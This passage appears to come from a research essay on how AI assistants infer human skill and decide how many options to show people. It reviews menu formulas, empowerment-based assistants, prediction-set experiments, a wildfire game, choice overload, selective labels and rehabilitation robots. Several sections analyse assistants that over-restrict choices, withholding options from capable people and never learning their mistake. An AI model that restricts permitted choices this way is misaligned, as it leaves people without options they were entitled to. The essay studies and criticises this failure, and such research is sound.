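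Separating the two skills would help in designing menus because a weakness in each needs a different remedy. Someone who knows which option they want but often clicks the one beside it needs larger buttons, and shortening the list may remove options they could have used. Someone who can't tell which option does what they want needs fewer options or better labels. The β in Heitzig and Potham's menu formula covers both cases, so an assistant that estimates only β would shorten the menu for both people.

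Results for real people are harder to check. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald (2024), in *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains*, developed a method that allows a person's errors to be larger in one direction than another and to change over time. It tracks 1,000 guesses about the person's skill and gives more weight to those that best predict the observed actions. In simulated darts, it was much more accurate than the older joint method for players with uneven errors. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald then applied both methods to fastballs thrown by six professional baseball pitchers. For Corey Kluber, one of the more accurate pitchers by walks per inning, the older method implied that 42% of pitches aimed at the middle of the strike zone would land in it, and the newer one implied 90%. They could not say which estimate was closer because nobody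 knows where the pitchers were aiming. An assistant that relied on these estimates would help the same person very differently depending on the method.

De Peuter and Kaski (2023), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, infer a person's goals and biases from how they respond to advice. Their assistant suggests an action, which the person can accept or reject. It assumes that the person first chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, then compares it with the suggestion and switches with a probability that rises with the expected gain from switching. After each response, the assistant updates a joint belief about the person's goals and biases. It also considers what it might learn when planning its suggestions, since a suggestion that only some people would accept reveals more about the person than one that everyone would accept.

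In one test, simulated users planned a day trip with an assistant, choosing from 100 places to visit. About half had an anchoring bias and wouldn't consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route. If a user rejects a distant museum, the assistant can't tell whether they dislike museums or only the distance. If they later accept a museum nearby, the bias becomes the better explanation. Over 75 runs, the assistant that inferred whether each user had the bias led to better trips than one that assumed every user had it and one that assumed none did. The difference was significant after 11 interactions.

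In the second test, simulated users who overestimated or underestimated demand managed stocks of three products. Over 20 runs, users who received advice earned an average reward of 185.5, compared with 123.7 for users without help and 187.6 for a program that knew the users' goals and made every decision itself. Assuming all users were optimistic, all pessimistic or all unbiased again gave worse results than inferring the bias.

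These comparisons support learning about individuals instead of assuming one type of person, but they are weaker evidence that the inferences were accurate. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage over automated methods to the use of advice, because users could ignore bad suggestions. They also simulated users who behaved according to the assistant's own model of people, and did not test what happens when that model is wrong. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't always separate a person's biases from their goals. For example, someone who wants A and someone who wants B but mistakes A for it will both click A. If the second person makes the same mistake every time, observing more clicks won't distinguish them.

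### Corrections and undo

An undo can show that a choice was wrong before the assistant knows the right one, but people don't undo every mistake. Suppose users notice and reverse half of their wrong choices on the 18-option menu. An undo still multiplies the odds that the user is skilled by 0.34, because halving the undo rates of both skilled and unskilled users leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A choice the user lets stand is now weaker evidence of skill, and should multiply the odds by only 1.35 instead of 2.5.

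If the assistant counts every choice a person leaves in place as correct, it will overestimate their skill. The novice leaves in place the 30% of choices that were right and half of the 70% that were wrong, or about 65% in total. Someone with a β of about 3.5 would choose correctly that often, so the assistant would show the novice about 31 options instead of 6.

The problem is worse if skilled users are also better at noticing their mistakes. If they catch 90% of their errors and novices catch 30%, both undo about 21% of their choices, so an undo no longer distinguishes the two groups. People also undo things for reasons unrelated to ability, such as trying out a feature or changing their mind. A skilled user who explores a program freely could therefore look less capable than a novice who never notices a mistake. Asking people from time to time whether they got what they wanted would help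 separate these cases, but it would also interrupt them.

### Learning a person's influence without measuring skill

Some newer methods drop the skill parameter and learn directly from behaviour. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase a person's effective empowerment. This measures how much information the person's current action carries about later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave.

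One method estimates how much a person's action influences the future by training a program on recorded behaviour to distinguish the states that followed a moment from states drawn from other moments. One part of the program receives the person's action as input and another part doesn't. If including the action makes the real future much easier to recognise, the action had a large influence. The assistant receives the difference between the two parts' scores as its reward, and learns by trial and error to help create situations in which that difference is large.

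Myers and colleagues tested the method in the block-moving gridworld that Du and colleagues had used. The new method and the older one performed similarly with two blocks, but with more blocks the new method did better and the older one did worse than an assistant acting at random. They also tested the method in a cooperative cooking game, where the assistant played alongside a simulated player trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the new method earned an average reward of 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that tried to infer the player's reward function. These results show that the method can handle more complicated settings, but Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people.

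The method can be used without knowing the goal, but its measure doesn't distinguish intended from accidental influence. On the menu, if users are equally likely to want any option, both the novice and the skilled user click every item equally often, and each click fully determines what the program does next. Effective empowerment is therefore log2 k for both users, or 5.75 bits with 54 options, even though the novice usually gets something they didn't want. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment here would keep adding options, as would one that maximised ordinary empowerment.

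The measure can also underrate someone with steady habits. If a skilled user chooses the same option every day, an observer can predict the choice, so the click carries no information and effective empowerment is zero. The user could have chosen any other option, but the measure counts only the choices they make.

Myers and colleagues do connect their measure to people's goals. They prove that, over long enough horizons,

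√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward,

where e is about 2.718. The proof assumes that people follow the Boltzmann rule, that their goals are spread evenly over the possible states, and that they can eventually reach every state. The one-step menu falls outside these conditions. Even where the theorem applies, the reward it guarantees depends on β, which the method never estimates.

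*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the same idea to programs that suggest code. Ellis and colleagues reason that typing easily predicted text gives a programmer little influence, so the assistant should write that text and stop where a real decision begins. During training, they cut existing solutions to programming problems at random points, and a language model estimates the probability of the original continuation up to each possible length. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold, 2^(−η), where the researchers choose η.

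Eighteen people tested the new assistant, each working on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes without help and then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. The comparison assistant was the same language model without the special training, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) preferred the new assistant (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 against 12.9).

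The preference result is encouraging for a small study, but it doesn't show that people could do more. The new assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so participants may have liked it just because it interrupted them less. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which left less to delete. Relative to the average length of a suggestion, people deleted more with the new assistant, about 22% against 16%, although the suggestions they accepted may have differed from the average.

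The method also makes assumptions about ability. In the summary for the 2026 ICML conference, Ellis and colleagues describe training on text that the assistant is "confident every human would write". But a beginner may not understand or be able to check a line that is routine for an experienced programmer. A confused beginner is also hard to predict, so the method can mistake confusion for an important decision and stop helping. What the programmer has already typed may hint at their level, but the probability threshold, set by η, is the same for everyone. In the user study, η was 4, so the assistant learned from continuations with an estimated probability as low as about 6%. In the main simulations, η was 0.32, so the probability had to be at least 80%.

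Moreover, the assistant learned to predict writing by a language model, not by people. Gemma-3-27B-it wrote all 4,138 training solutions and also played the programmer in the main simulations, where the trained assistants beat every comparison method in the share of problems solved. The result did not depend entirely on this overlap, because the method again led to more solved problems than the comparison methods when Ellis and colleagues repeated the simulations with a different language model as the programmer.

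The editor in the user study recorded every accepted suggestion and every typed character, so a later version could adjust the threshold for each programmer. That version would have to infer whether a programmer who deletes accepted code misjudged the suggestion or changed their plan.

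## Experiments on how many options to leave people

A designer can also skip the capability model, show people different numbers of options and measure how well they do. Two large experiments did this, one with photographs and one with a firefighting game. In both, a machine-learning system decided which options to remove. These experiments are the closest human evidence on option clutter and over-restriction. However, each scored people on a single task, and neither estimated anyone's empowerment or effective power.

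### Shortening a list of labels

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 people to identify distorted photographs, each showing one of 16 things, such as a dog, a truck or a clock. With all 16 labels to choose from, people were right 76.0% of the time, while an image classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The researchers then had the classifier shorten the list of labels. They collected 194,407 choices, covering every list their method could produce.

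The method, conformal prediction, uses a classifier's scores to build a set of labels that includes the correct one with a chosen frequency. The researchers set aside 120 photographs and, for each, subtracted the classifier's score for the correct label from 1. They then chose an error rate α and set a threshold so that about 1 − α of the 120 results were at or below it. For a new photograph, the set includes every label whose score, subtracted from 1, is at or below that threshold. With α = 0.05, the set includes the correct label about 95% of the time.

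Lowering α can add labels to a list but never removes any, so the lists are nested. At the same α, a clear photograph may get one label and a blurred photograph six. In the main version of the experiment, people had to choose from the list, so they were certain to be wrong when the right label was missing, but otherwise had fewer wrong labels to reject.

A list with only the classifier's top label would reproduce the classifier's accuracy, and a list of all 16 labels reproduces people's accuracy without help. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found the best setting between these extremes, but they plot the accuracies without listing the figures. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of the possible gain, using a simulated person based on the answers people gave to the same photographs without help. The simulated person was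 right 77.1% of the time alone and 91.9% with the best nested lists, compared with 85.7% for the classifier.

Narrowing the options helped because the classifier had information about the answer. Under the menu rule, someone who finds the right one of 16 options 76% of the time has a β of about 3.9 and, with ζ = 2, could use a menu of about 46 options, so an assistant with no idea which label was right would leave all 16 on the list. The experiment supports removing options that are probably wrong, which is different from offering fewer options because a person seems unskilled.

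### Learning the best setting from people's choices

The 120 reserved photographs give 120 possible thresholds, and testing each separately would take many answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shorten the search with a monotonicity assumption. Under this assumption, someone who finds the right label on a longer list would also have found it on any shorter list that still contains it.

One answer then gives the result for many settings. If a person picks the right label from a list of five, every shorter list that contains this label counts as a success, and every list without it counts as a failure. If the person picks the wrong label even though the right one is on the list, every longer list counts as a failure.

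The researchers build this assumption into a bandit algorithm, which tries out settings and gradually drops those that do badly. Each round starts with the middle setting, so one answer scores at least half of the settings. About seven answers are enough to score all 120 once, whereas an ordinary algorithm would need 120. After each round, the researchers' algorithm drops any setting whose highest plausible accuracy is below another setting's lowest. When the researchers replayed the recorded answers, the algorithms that used the assumption lost less accuracy during the search than those that didn't.

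No experiment can test the assumption directly, because the same person can't see a photograph for the first time with two different lists. The researchers instead tested a weaker version, that people are more accurate on average with a shorter list that contains the answer. This was true except for the easiest photographs, which people almost always got right anyway.

If the stronger assumption fails, the resulting errors favour short lists, because the algorithm credits a success to shorter lists and counts a failure against longer ones, but never does the reverse. The damage may be small. When the researchers shuffled each photograph's successes and failures among the lists that contained the right answer, the setting the algorithm chose was only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

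The study also compared the α that its algorithm learned from people's actual choices with the α chosen by an earlier method, which relied on a model of people's abilities. The earlier method assumed that people follow a multinomial logit model, which is the Boltzmann rule with a separate weight for each possible confusion, and estimated the weights from people's unaided answers. If people label 60% of dogs as dogs, 20% as cats and 20% as bears, the model predicts that removing "bear" from the list will raise their accuracy on dogs to 60/80, or 75%. The α learned from actual choices gave significantly better results. The model's errors therefore lowered people's accuracy, even though the researchers had fitted it to human answers on the same kind of task.

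### Compulsory and optional lists

In a second version of the experiment, people could choose "Other" and then pick a label that was not on the list. They were less accurate with this optional list at every competitive setting, even though it let them choose the right label when the list left it out.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the lower accuracy by comparing two counts from the optional version. People chose correctly when the list lacked the right label less often than they chose wrongly when the list included it. But the second count includes people who chose a wrong label from the list, which also happens when the list is compulsory. A better measure of the harm done by the extra freedom would count only the people who chose a label outside a list that contained the right one. The experiment shows that the extra freedom lowered accuracy on this task, but the reason is uncertain.

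The participants were also online workers looking at everyday objects. A specialist may be better at noticing that the right answer is missing, and the researchers call for studies with experts such as doctors.

### People who were right without help

Requiring people to choose from a list can raise average accuracy but still lead some people to wrong answers when they would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. It is over-restriction measured against a known goal. Under the monotonicity assumption, its frequency is the share of cases in which a person chose the right label unaided and the system would have left that label off the list.

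A designer can estimate this share from unaided answers before anyone uses the system, and then allow only settings that keep the expected harm below a chosen limit. With n test cases, the rule is to accept a setting if

(n × observed harm rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

The added 1 allows for the next case, which might be harmful. With 99 cases, a limit of 5% allows the system to harm at most four people in the test. The limit applies to the average over everyone, so most of the harm could still fall on one group.

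The researchers applied this to the photographs with five classifiers of different accuracy. Every setting that removed any labels caused some harm. A limit of 1% excluded the settings that gave people the highest average accuracy. A designer who tunes only for accuracy would therefore accept more over-restriction than this limit allows.

The estimate is much less certain without the strong form of monotonicity. If shorter lists help only on average, some people who succeed with the full list might fail with a short one that contains the answer. The upper bound on harm then also includes everyone who was wrong when working alone but whose short list contains the right answer. People working alone were wrong about a quarter of the time on these photographs, so the upper bound can be more than 20 percentage points above the lower one.

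### One setting for people of different ability

The photograph study tuned α for the average participant. The researchers divided people into a more accurate half and a less accurate half and examined how list length affected each. They report that shorter lists containing the right answer helped on all but the easy photographs. But they did not look for the best α for each half, so we can't tell from the study whether the more accurate half would have done best with longer lists.

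*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extreme users for whom a single shared setting would work badly. One, called an expert verifier, always recognises the right answer if it is on the list. The other picks from the list at random. Suppose the right answer is the classifier's first choice 85% of the time and among its first three choices 97% of the time. With lists of one, three and 16 labels, the verifier is right 85%, 97% and 100% of the time, and the guesser 85%, 32% and 6%. If the two are equally common, a list of one label has the highest average accuracy. But the verifier then has no choice, and is wrong on the 15% of photographs that they could have identified from a longer list.

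De Toni and colleagues simulate people of different ability and report results separately for each ability level, using the best α for that level. The table shows their results for a task with ten labels and a classifier that is right 70% of the time. The nested lists use the same scoring method as the photograph study. The lists in the last column are also based on which labels the person confuses.

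| Person alone | With nested lists | With lists fitted to the person's confusions |
|---|---|---|
| 69.3% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| 64.4% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| 54.0% | 73.7% | 78.4% |
| 38.2% | 71.4% | 78.2% |

*Average accuracy, from De Toni and colleagues.*

Narrowing helps the least able person most, but it also helps the most able. Fitted lists also help the least able person much more than they help the most able. However, the program that built the fitted lists had the true model of each simulated person. With real people, errors in the model could reduce or reverse the advantage of fitted lists.

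A small example from the same paper shows why the best list may not be nested. Three labels, A, B and C, have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. The person never confuses B and C, but mistakes each of them for A 40% of the time. When A is right, they guess among the labels on the list. With all three labels they are right 49% of the time, the best result for any nested list. Removing A raises this to 60%, even though A is the most likely answer.

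Effective power is also higher with the shorter list here. If recognising each label counts as a separate goal and ζ = 2, the person has −0.27 bits with all three labels and 1 bit with only the last two. But the shorter list stops them from ever giving the first label, which is the one that is most often right. A designer should therefore check which goals a list makes impossible, as well as the average accuracy or the total power.

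### Narrowing moves in a wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a task with many steps. In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 games in which a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles. On each turn, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, trying to keep as many tiles as possible from catching fire. An AI agent trained on the game scores each burning tile, and the system fades out some tiles so the player can't choose them.

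The parameter ε controls how much choice the player has. The system rescales the AI agent's scores so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0, then permits every tile within ε of the best. If four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, the player can choose between two when ε = 0.1 and among three when ε = 0.3. At ε = 1, the player can choose any burning tile. The number of permitted tiles changes from turn to turn, and players have the most choice when the AI agent rates many tiles about equally.

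The system also adds a small random amount to every score except the highest. This prevents a tiny change in ε from abruptly changing which tiles are available, so average results vary smoothly with ε. The tuning algorithm can then test a few values of ε and draw conclusions about nearby values. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half. It discards any interval whose result is too far below the best, splits the remaining intervals in half and repeats with more games.

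The proof that results vary smoothly barely helps in practice with deciding how far apart the tests can be. With the study's settings, its bound allows the total reward to change by about 1.6 million times the largest possible one-turn reward for each unit of ε. The researchers ran the algorithm with a much smaller constant, 150, and the algorithm found the best setting in the recorded data.

Players did best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12. Their average reward was then 29.65% higher than when they played without help, and 2.31% higher than the AI agent's. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so players with help lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than players without it, and the AI agent alone lost about 28% fewer. Most of the improvement therefore came from following the AI agent closely, and the choice left to players added a little more.

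The curve starts near the AI agent's own result at ε = 0, where players almost always have one permitted move, peaks while they still have few, and ends at the unaided players' result at ε = 1. The large gain over unaided play and the big sample are strong evidence that narrowing the choice helped in this game. The 2.31% gain over the AI agent is less certain. The researchers report it for the best range of ε among those they tested, so it may be too high for the reason Smith and Winkler give. The researchers did find the difference statistically significant (p = 0.01).

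Straitouri and colleagues used the same ε for every player and every turn, and did not report results by ability. They suggest varying ε with the state of the game. Varying it between players would be difficult with their algorithm, because one of their example searches used 30,000 draws from the recorded games and each participant played only ten games. An assistant that tuned ε for one person would need to use other people's data or a capability model after all.

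### What a score for one goal leaves out

In both experiments, the goal was known and the system that removed options pursued it well. An assistant that tries to preserve a person's control usually doesn't know the person's goal, and when it doesn't, a narrow list of options can look better than it is.

In the photograph task, suppose that people are equally accurate on all 16 categories and that the goals are to name each one correctly. With ζ = 2, raising accuracy from 76% to 92% increases effective power from 3.21 to 3.76 bits. Suppose instead that the person might want to attach any of the 16 labels to a given photograph, perhaps to file it with others for a project. If they can reliably click the label they want, they have 4 bits of power with the full list and 1 bit with a list of two. Shortening the list therefore helps with the first family of goals but takes away most of the person's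 power over the second.

Similarly, a player in the wildfire game might care most about one corner of the forest. The AI agent scores moves by the total number of tiles saved, so the system could block the move that would protect that corner, and the player's score might still go up. Neither experiment measured this kind of loss, and both gave participants a reason to pursue the scored goal. In the wildfire game, the top 10% of players received double pay.

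The optional list in the photograph study lowered accuracy, but it kept every label available, so someone with an unusual aim could still choose the label they wanted. An assistant that is unsure of the goal has more reason to accept lower accuracy than the designers of an image-labelling task do. A compulsory list also prevents the assistant from seeing what people would have chosen outside it, so the assistant may never learn that the list was too short.

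### When more options put people off

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez based their monotonicity assumption partly on research into choice overload, in which a larger selection leaves people worse off. The best-known experiment, by Iyengar and Lepper in 2000, compared displays of 6 and 24 jams. Later results conflict. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2022, revised August 2026) reviews two meta-analyses and several attempts to repeat earlier experiments.

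Scheibehenne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis covered 63 experiments and found an average effect of zero, with large differences between studies. Direct replications by Scheibehenne in 2008 and by Greifeneder and colleagues in 2010 had failed. Chernev and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of 99 experiments identified four conditions that make choice overload more likely: a difficult decision, for example under time pressure; options that are hard to compare; uncertainty about one's own preferences; and a goal that doesn't commit the person to choosing, such as browsing.

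These conditions suggest that an assistant can't set a safe number of options from a person's general ability alone. The same person may manage 50 familiar commands but struggle with five insurance plans. In the menu rule, β would depend on the kind of option as well as the user.

Dean and colleagues argue that the usual test misses many cases of overload. It compares how often people choose nothing from a small set and from a large one. About 12% of people bought a jam from the set of six. If each jam appealed to people independently, about 40% should buy one from the set of 24. If only 15% did, the effect of overload would be large, but the usual test would not detect it because 15% is still more than 12%.

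They therefore ran an experiment with a default and 12 options, each a sum of numbers written out in words. Each person chose from ten sets, including one with all 12 options. People chose the default more often from the full set than from some of the smaller sets, which is evidence of overload. The effect appeared even with only two options and the default. People chose the default more often there than the researchers' model predicted from their choices with one option. Dean and colleagues deliberately picked a task likely to cause overload, so the result shows that their test can detect overload, not that overload is common.

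The older comparison can be more useful for an assistant choosing a menu. On average, people in this experiment chose the default more often from the small sets than from the full set, so an assistant that doesn't know which small set suits a person would not get them to choose something more often by showing a random one. Overload studies of this kind measure how often people decline to choose, whereas option clutter in the menu example means choosing wrongly. The photograph study measures wrong choices directly, but its participants could not decline to choose.

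Dean and colleagues also mention a reason the monotonicity assumption might fail. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one alternative, but not clearly worse than another, can push people towards the first. If the first is the right answer, the longer list would make people more accurate, so removing an option that nobody wants could do harm.

Options that are hard to compare make overload more likely, so arranging them better might help without removing any. The menu formula gives a rough estimate of the gain. With a single list of 36 options, the novice (β = 2) had 0.13 bits. If the assistant sorts the options into six groups of six, and the novice chooses a group as reliably as an option within it, they succeed 36% of the time and have 2.19 bits. The skilled user (β = 4) also gains, from 3.74 bits to 4.66. Both have more power than with the best single list, ignoring the small discount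 for an extra click.

This calculation depends on people understanding the groups. If the novice's β is only 1 when choosing a group, they have 0.67 bits, less than the 1.09 bits they would have with a plain list of six. A search box has a similar limitation, because it gives little help to people who don't know the program's word for what they want.

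## Why an underestimate of ability can go uncorrected

An assistant that underrates someone's ability shows them few options. The person then has little chance to display skill, so the assistant gathers little evidence that its estimate is too low and keeps showing few options. Heitzig and Potham touch on this problem when they warn that models used for making decisions will sometimes make performative predictions, which influence the outcome they describe. For example, an assistant that never shows someone a long menu because it predicts they can't handle one will never see evidence against that prediction.

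### Evidence per choice

How tightly this loop closes depends on the length of the menu. Suppose the user is in fact skilled (β = 4) and the assistant is deciding between that model and the novice (β = 2). The evidence per choice is the average natural logarithm of the factor by which a choice multiplies the odds, measured in nats:

evidence per choice = p_s ln(p_s / p_n) + (1 − p_s) ln[(1 − p_s) / (1 − p_n)],

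where p_s and p_n are the chances of a correct choice for the skilled user and the novice. With 6 options these are 0.916 and 0.596. A correct choice adds 0.43 nats and a wrong one subtracts 1.57, which averages to 0.26. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, so the assistant needs about 12 choices. Swapping p_s and p_n gives the figures for a user who is really a novice.

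| Menu | Nats per choice, user skilled | Choices to reach 20 to 1 | Nats per choice, user a novice | Choices to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 option | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 2 options | 0.07 | 41 | 0.13 | 23 |
| 6 options | 0.26 | 12 | 0.38 | 8 |
| 18 options | 0.45 | 7 | 0.47 | 6 |
| 54 options | 0.44 | 7 | 0.33 | 9 |

*Arithmetic from Heitzig and Potham's menu formula, assuming the assistant knows whether each choice was correct.*

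A menu of 6 items is short for the skilled user, but the assistant can still learn from it. Even if the assistant starts with odds of 20 to 1 that the user is a novice, about 23 choices will shift them to 20 to 1 that the user is skilled. The assistant learns nothing from a menu of one item, because everybody picks the only item correctly.

An ordinary design decision can lead to one-item menus. Suppose a designer sets ζ to 10 to keep errors rare, and the assistant averages power in bits over a skilled user and a novice, treating them as equally likely. Two options would give the skilled user 0.74 bits and the novice −0.83, so the average is slightly below the 0 bits of a single item. The assistant therefore shows one item and learns nothing about the user's skill, so the odds stay even and it shows one item again next time. A skilled user never gets the 6 options that would give them 1.32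 bits, even though the assistant never concluded that they were unskilled.

High levels of skill are especially hard to tell apart when the menu is short. With 6 options, an expert with β = 6 picks correctly 99% of the time and the skilled user 92%, so the assistant needs about 59 choices to distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1. With 54 options, it would need about 9.

### What a success leaves open

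On the table's figures, the two mistakes are about equally easy to discover if the assistant can use the Boltzmann rule to predict performance on a long menu from performance on a short one. It takes 12 choices to reveal that a skilled user has been given too few options (6), and 9 to reveal that a novice has been given too many (54). Without such a formula, the assistant has only the monotonicity assumption, that someone who succeeds with a longer menu would also succeed with a shorter one containing the same answer. The assistant then can't infer from success with a short menu that the person would succeed with a longer one.

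If the skilled user makes 100 choices from 6 options, about 92 are correct, but we can't tell from these whether the user would also have chosen correctly from 54. The other 8 are wrong, and under the assumption they count as failures on the longer menu too. The assistant can therefore conclude only that the user would sometimes have failed on the long menu. If it estimated the success rate there from those known results alone, it would get zero, when the true rate is 51%.

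The program's maintainers are also more likely to notice an overestimate of ability than an underestimate. A novice lost among 54 options complains and leaves a log full of undone commands, but few designers investigate a short menu that works.

The restriction can even make the skilled user appear to make mistakes. Suppose they are equally likely to need any of 54 functions and the menu shows 6. The function they need is missing eight times in nine, so they get what they want only about 10% of the time. If the assistant learns of these failures but assumes the right option was always on the menu, the user seems to do worse than someone clicking at random, who would succeed 17% of the time.

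### A worst-case set that never shrinks

The worst-case rule can fail even when the evidence is good, because in its plain form it never removes a model from the set. If the set contains β = 2 and β = 4, the assistant will show 6 options after a thousand correct choices, the same number it showed at the start.

The designer can have the assistant drop a model once another model makes the observed choices 20 times as probable. Each rival model then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever causing the true model to be dropped. Suppose the set contains β = 1, 2 and 4 and the user is skilled. The assistant starts with the 2-option menu that suits β = 1 and rules that model out after about 12 choices. It then shows 6 options, rules out β = 2 after about 8 more choices, and moves to 54 options.

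If the set also contains someone with β = 0.5, the assistant starts with a single item and never goes beyond it, so the most cautious set is the one that evidence cannot correct. A fixed rule for dropping models still gives most of a fixed set's protection against wishful thinking, provided the assistant can't also decide what counts as a correct choice.

### Selective labels

Statisticians meet a similar problem in courts and hospitals. When a judge decides whether to release defendants on bail, only those released can fail to appear in court, so nobody finds out what the detained ones would have done. The recorded outcomes depend on earlier decisions, so they are not a random sample. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as a core difficulty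 in evaluating AI systems for such decisions, because the data come from the same decision process that the system is meant to improve.

When an assistant withholds an option, there is no record of whether the person could have used it, just as there is no record of what a detained defendant would have done if released. Unlike a model that learns from judges' detention decisions, the assistant itself chooses what to withhold, so its own errors determine which records are missing.

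Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy uses differences between judges. It starts with the cases of the most lenient judge, who released the most people and so left the most outcomes on record. An algorithm then picks further defendants to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the two failure rates. A designer could treat menus the same way, starting with people who happened to get 54 options and working out how they would have fared with fewer. The comparison needs similar people on long and short menus, so it can't be made if the assistant gave everyone 6 options.

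*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds data for cases in which human experts consistently make the same decision, treating their consistency as evidence that they are right. That may be reasonable for experienced doctors who decide independently. Carelessly applying the method to an assistant's decisions would make the loop worse, because an assistant that has withheld the same 48 options ten thousand times has only repeated one estimate.

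### When help changes the ability it measures

So far, we have assumed that the person's skill is fixed and the assistant only fails to see it. But research on robots that help people relearn movements after a stroke suggests that the ability a robot measures depends on the help it gives, because people often put in less effort when it helps. Researchers call this slacking, though *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) describes it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small.

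Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, give two examples of people making less effort when a robot helps them. People with incomplete spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy walking in a robot that guided them stiffly than when a therapist helped them by hand. And when a more compliant robot learned how much support stroke patients needed to reach for things, the patients let it take over most of the work of lifting their arms.

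*Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011) measured how much a person's apparent ability can change. Thirteen people with an arm weakened by stroke followed a target on a screen while a robot supported the arm. The arm's full weight was taken as the force the robot needed to support it when the person relaxed completely. In the ordinary task, people carried about half the weight themselves. When they also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen, they carried about a quarter, the robot made up the difference, and their vertical tracking error doubled. A beep that sped up as the error grew brought effort and accuracy back close to their earlier levels, even with the distraction.

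The arm was equally strong throughout, so a robot that estimated strength from the supported weight would have been wrong by a factor of two within one session. The effect of the beep also suggests that telling people how they are doing can replace some of the help.

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, worked out how quickly a robot has to reduce its help. In their model, a person's muscle force on each step is a fraction of the force on the step before, plus a correction for the last error. This fraction, called the forgetting factor, averaged 0.76 for people walking on a treadmill. The robot follows a similar rule with its own forgetting factor, which their formula sets at 0.40. If errors stay near zero for five steps, the person's force falls to about 25% of its starting value and the robot's to 1%, after which the person has to take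 up the load again.

The researchers tested this on ten healthy people. A robot pushed the left leg upward as it swung forward, to imitate an impairment, while a second force helped cancel the push. With the robot's factor at 0.40, this help declined but never reached zero, because the robot treated normal variation between steps as error. Once they had the robot ignore variation within a person's usual range, the help faded to zero for everyone. They then raised the factor to 0.90 for four participants. The robot's helping force now faded more slowly than the person's own force, and the robot took over the task.

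This work concerns muscles, and people choosing from menus may not behave the same way. If they do, the assistant could become more confident in an underestimate as it collects more data. For example, a skilled user might stop concentrating because a 6-option menu takes so little effort, and pick only as reliably as someone with β = 2. Further choices would then support the novice model. If the menu suddenly grew to 54 options, the user might at first still perform like a novice, until they started paying attention again.

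The evidence on slacking is also mixed. *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training* reports that neither stroke survivors nor healthy people came to rely on a robot that helped them lift their feet, although the researchers had expected them to. The researchers suggest that visual feedback kept the patients motivated and that 50 steps of continuous help may have been too few for the healthy group to start relying on it. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, help would have increased over the five trials if people were slacking. It did not, but only two patients took part.

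Whether slacking slows recovery is harder to establish. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites a study in which patients who slacked more improved less. But patients with worse injuries might both slack more and improve less, so the correlation doesn't prove that slacking slows recovery. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early walking robot that did nothing to counter slacking, and in the other, the robot moved patients' wrists while they stayed passive.

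If lack of practice does hold people back, an underestimate can become true. Emken and colleagues' participants learned to counteract the push fully only when the robot's help had faded away. A novice who sees only 6 commands for a year may still be a novice at the end, in which case the assistant's estimate will have been accurate throughout. Heitzig and Potham expect that an assistant maximising long-term power would want to teach people useful skills, but it can account for the benefit of teaching only if its capability model allows β to rise with practice.

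### Longer menus as tests

The assistant can help correct an underestimate by occasionally showing a longer menu, which matters most when the usual menu is very short. If it normally shows 6 options and replaces one menu in ten with a menu of 18, ten choices by a skilled user give 2.8 nats of evidence instead of 2.6. If it normally shows one item, only the long menus provide evidence, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 67 menus in total.

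A test menu can be short. If the assistant shows a single item because it can't rule out a user with β = 0.5, adding a second option is enough to distinguish that user from the skilled one in about 8 choices. The less reliable user loses 0.37 bits per test, but would lose 2.8 with an 18-option menu.

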